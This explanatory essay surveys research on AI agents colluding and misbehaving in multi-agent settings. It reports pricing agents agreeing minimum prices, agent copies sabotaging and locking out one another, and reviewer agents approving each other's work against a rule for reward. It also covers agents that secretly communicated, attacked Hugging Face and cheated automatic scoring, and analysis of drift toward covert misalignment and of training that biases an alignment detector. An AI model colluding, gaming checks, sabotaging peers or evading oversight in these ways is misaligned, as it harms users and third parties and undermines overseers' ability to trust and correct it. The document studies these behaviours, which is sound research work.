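Models can reach high prices without training in the market. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, each instructed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list.

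As with the Q-learning sellers, high prices alone do not show that the agents would punish a price cut. Copies of one model may choose the same price only because they receive the same information.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) summarizes other studies of language models in markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that harmless-looking phrases in the prompt changed how much pricing agents colluded. Lin and colleagues found that firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without instructions to do so. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion survived when the models differed in size, but not when one seller was a Q-learner. Adding sellers generally reduced collusion. These results depend on what the models learned before they entered the market, so the studies do not test whether learning in the market leads to collusion.

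Anthropic found the same uniformity in other tasks. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117. A mixed equilibrium requires agents to randomize independently, which copies with similar contexts may fail to do. Anthropic expects more varied behaviour outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different developers.

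Anthropic also gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Agents from every model tested assumed that the other agents were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage their work. Over 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98 per cent of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Some Mythos agents first locked the others out and only later restored their access.

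The weights never changed during these runs, so the differences between models must come from their earlier training. The runs also don't show whether a truce in place at the end of four hours would survive training, in which agents that break truces might earn more and become more common.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Cahyono tested what keeps collusion going once it has formed. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's work under a rule that allowed approval only with complete evidence. The evidence was always too long to send, so the rule required them to refuse approval. But they earned 10 points for each verdict that correctly judged the work, which usually favoured approval. Rewarded pairs often learned to approve each other's work despite the rule, while agents that never received rewards never colluded.

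Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second mutual approval, then resumed it several times with one condition changed. Each of three models had 15 histories. The table shows the percentage of later rounds in which both agents approved.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
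| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the reward stops, approving and refusing earn the same, so the agents gain nothing by changing their behavior. A Q-learner with no further rewards to learn from might also continue as before. The unexplained penalty may be a weaker test than it appears, because it may have done little more than create another tie. With the penalty, a correct approval earned 10 − 10 = 0 points, the same as a mistaken refusal if wrong verdicts go unrewarded.

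Replacing one agent ended mutual approval because the newcomer always refused. The remaining agent still approved in 73 per cent of its verdicts in GPT-6-Luna runs, 99 per cent in DeepSeek runs and 56 per cent in Gemini runs. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to approve as well. Collusion formed again within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. The figures for Gemini were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, with or without an experienced agent. Collusion also returned in 69 of the 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

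Q-learning sellers, by contrast, usually lose their high prices when they meet a new rival. Cahyono's explanation is that a seller's policy fits one partner, whereas these agents learned that a summary is enough evidence, whoever sends it. The comparison is limited because the tasks also differ. A high price is profitable only if the rival keeps its price high too, but the reward for a correct verdict does not depend on the partner's approval. Cahyono also tried two market games, but new agents in those games did not start out competing, so there was no way to tell persistent collusion from ordinary behaviour.

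When Cahyono cut the histories off before the first mutual approval and changed the rule to allow summaries, 88 of the first 90 verdicts were approvals, even though the record was mostly refusals. The agents were therefore not simply repeating their last action. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna agents that could remember only their most recent rounds, collusion lasted only while some rewarded rounds remained in memory. This suggests that the record of past rewards sustained the collusion, at least in that model.

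Collusion also nearly stopped once complete evidence could be sent, which made the rule possible to follow. Agents that had colluded then approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The rates of persistence may be higher than they would be for agents in general, because Cahyono selected pairs that had already colluded within ten rounds.

### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their behaviour, based on about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat the automatic scoring.

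Some of this work relied on what METR calls self-risking experiments, in which an agent endangered its own task to gather information for the others. Some agents recruited volunteers, looking for those with little of their budget left and sometimes pressuring them heavily. Many volunteers also believed they could no longer pass, because they had seen the answer by a forbidden route and expected the scoring program to check for this.

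That belief was wrong because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answer they had. Submitting ended an agent's run, so it could not discover the mistake and try again. This resembles a self-confirming equilibrium.

One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated before agreeing to an experiment. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another deleted its planned experiment minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own task too high. A third promised to take part, tried to delay, and agreed again under pressure, though METR could not confirm that it carried out the experiment. The agents' willingness to help therefore had limits, and in many cases they thought they had little left to lose.

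Training may explain this behaviour, but the investigation did not establish how; METR and OpenAI had agreed to exclude that question. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the sociology researcher Or Rubin offers three hypotheses: that training made the agents too ready to please, that they absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or that multi-agent training rewarded a group's success. Nobody has tested these against one another on the agents involved.

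If policy gradient training scores each run separately, an agent that gives up a task it could have completed to help others earns less reward, so training makes that choice less likely. If the run would fail anyway, helping others doesn't lower the agent's reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. A shared reward could encourage sacrifice in both cases. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the main model, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of reward it used.

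### Traits that reward does not affect

If training never acts on a trait, it might seem that the trait will eventually change. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, develop an argument of this kind about AI systems whose goals initially match their developers' intentions:

1. Further training and growing memories keep changing a system's tendencies.
2. Developers detect some harmful changes and correct them.
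3. Nothing removes the harmful changes that escape detection.
4. Undetected harmful tendencies therefore become more common over time.

The last step needs more than the absence of selection against a trait, because a neutral variant rarely takes over a large population by chance. Suppose all variants perform equally well, but systems without the trait keep gaining it at rate $m$ and systems with it keep losing it at rate $r$. The trait's share then settles at $m/(m+r)$. If $r$ is nine times $m$, the share settles at 10 per cent, even without selection against the trait.

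Clymer and colleagues recognize that the argument depends on such an asymmetry. One candidate is that there are many more ways for a system to be covertly misaligned than aligned. This would cause drift only if training could move a system between the two groups without losing reward, and ended up more often in the larger one. They know of no tests of these claims, and conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign.

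They also simulated 10,000 agents that could switch from aligned to misaligned but not back. The program replaced each detected misaligned agent with an aligned one that took its drift rate and detectability from values in the population. Alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the program soon removed most of the detectable agents that drifted quickly. When slow drifters were rare at the start, more misalignment built up before the decline slowed. Some decline was inevitable in this model because undetectable agents that became misaligned were never replaced.

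Drift also needs a source of variation. During self-play, this can come from noisy updates, as in SPIRAL's collapse of reasoning. A model with fixed weights can vary only through its context and the randomness of its replies. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping both memories ended collusion in all 45 histories, so changes in behavior could not build up across resets. They could build up if agents kept long-term memories or left messages for their successors, as some of the agents in the OpenAI incident did.

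A third difficulty is that a neural network's traits do not vary independently. A mutation in a simulated population of automata can change only how a policy responds to defection, but a language model uses the same weights in every situation, so reward in one situation can change behaviour in another. In SPIRAL, training on poker substantially improved performance in mathematics, which earned no reward. Such side effects can also be harmful. Clymer and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's earlier safety training.

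Shared weights may preserve an unrewarded trait if useful abilities depend on it, or they may remove it much faster than random drift would. Training that keeps a model close to a reference policy can also preserve a trait.

Training against a detector is different because reward acts on the trait, or at least on its appearance. In a second toy model, Clymer and colleagues trained four numbers that stood for capability, alignment, and the bias and noise of an alignment detector. Occasional small nudges pushed alignment down. Each time the detector reported a problem, training both increased alignment and made the detector slightly more lenient, so misalignment gradually accumulated. When the nudges were removed, false alarms alone led training to bias the detector. Reward favours this bias, so it grows by selection instead of neutral drift. In a real network, misleading the detector might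 also damage representations that the model needs for other tasks, and the resulting loss of reward would then oppose the change.
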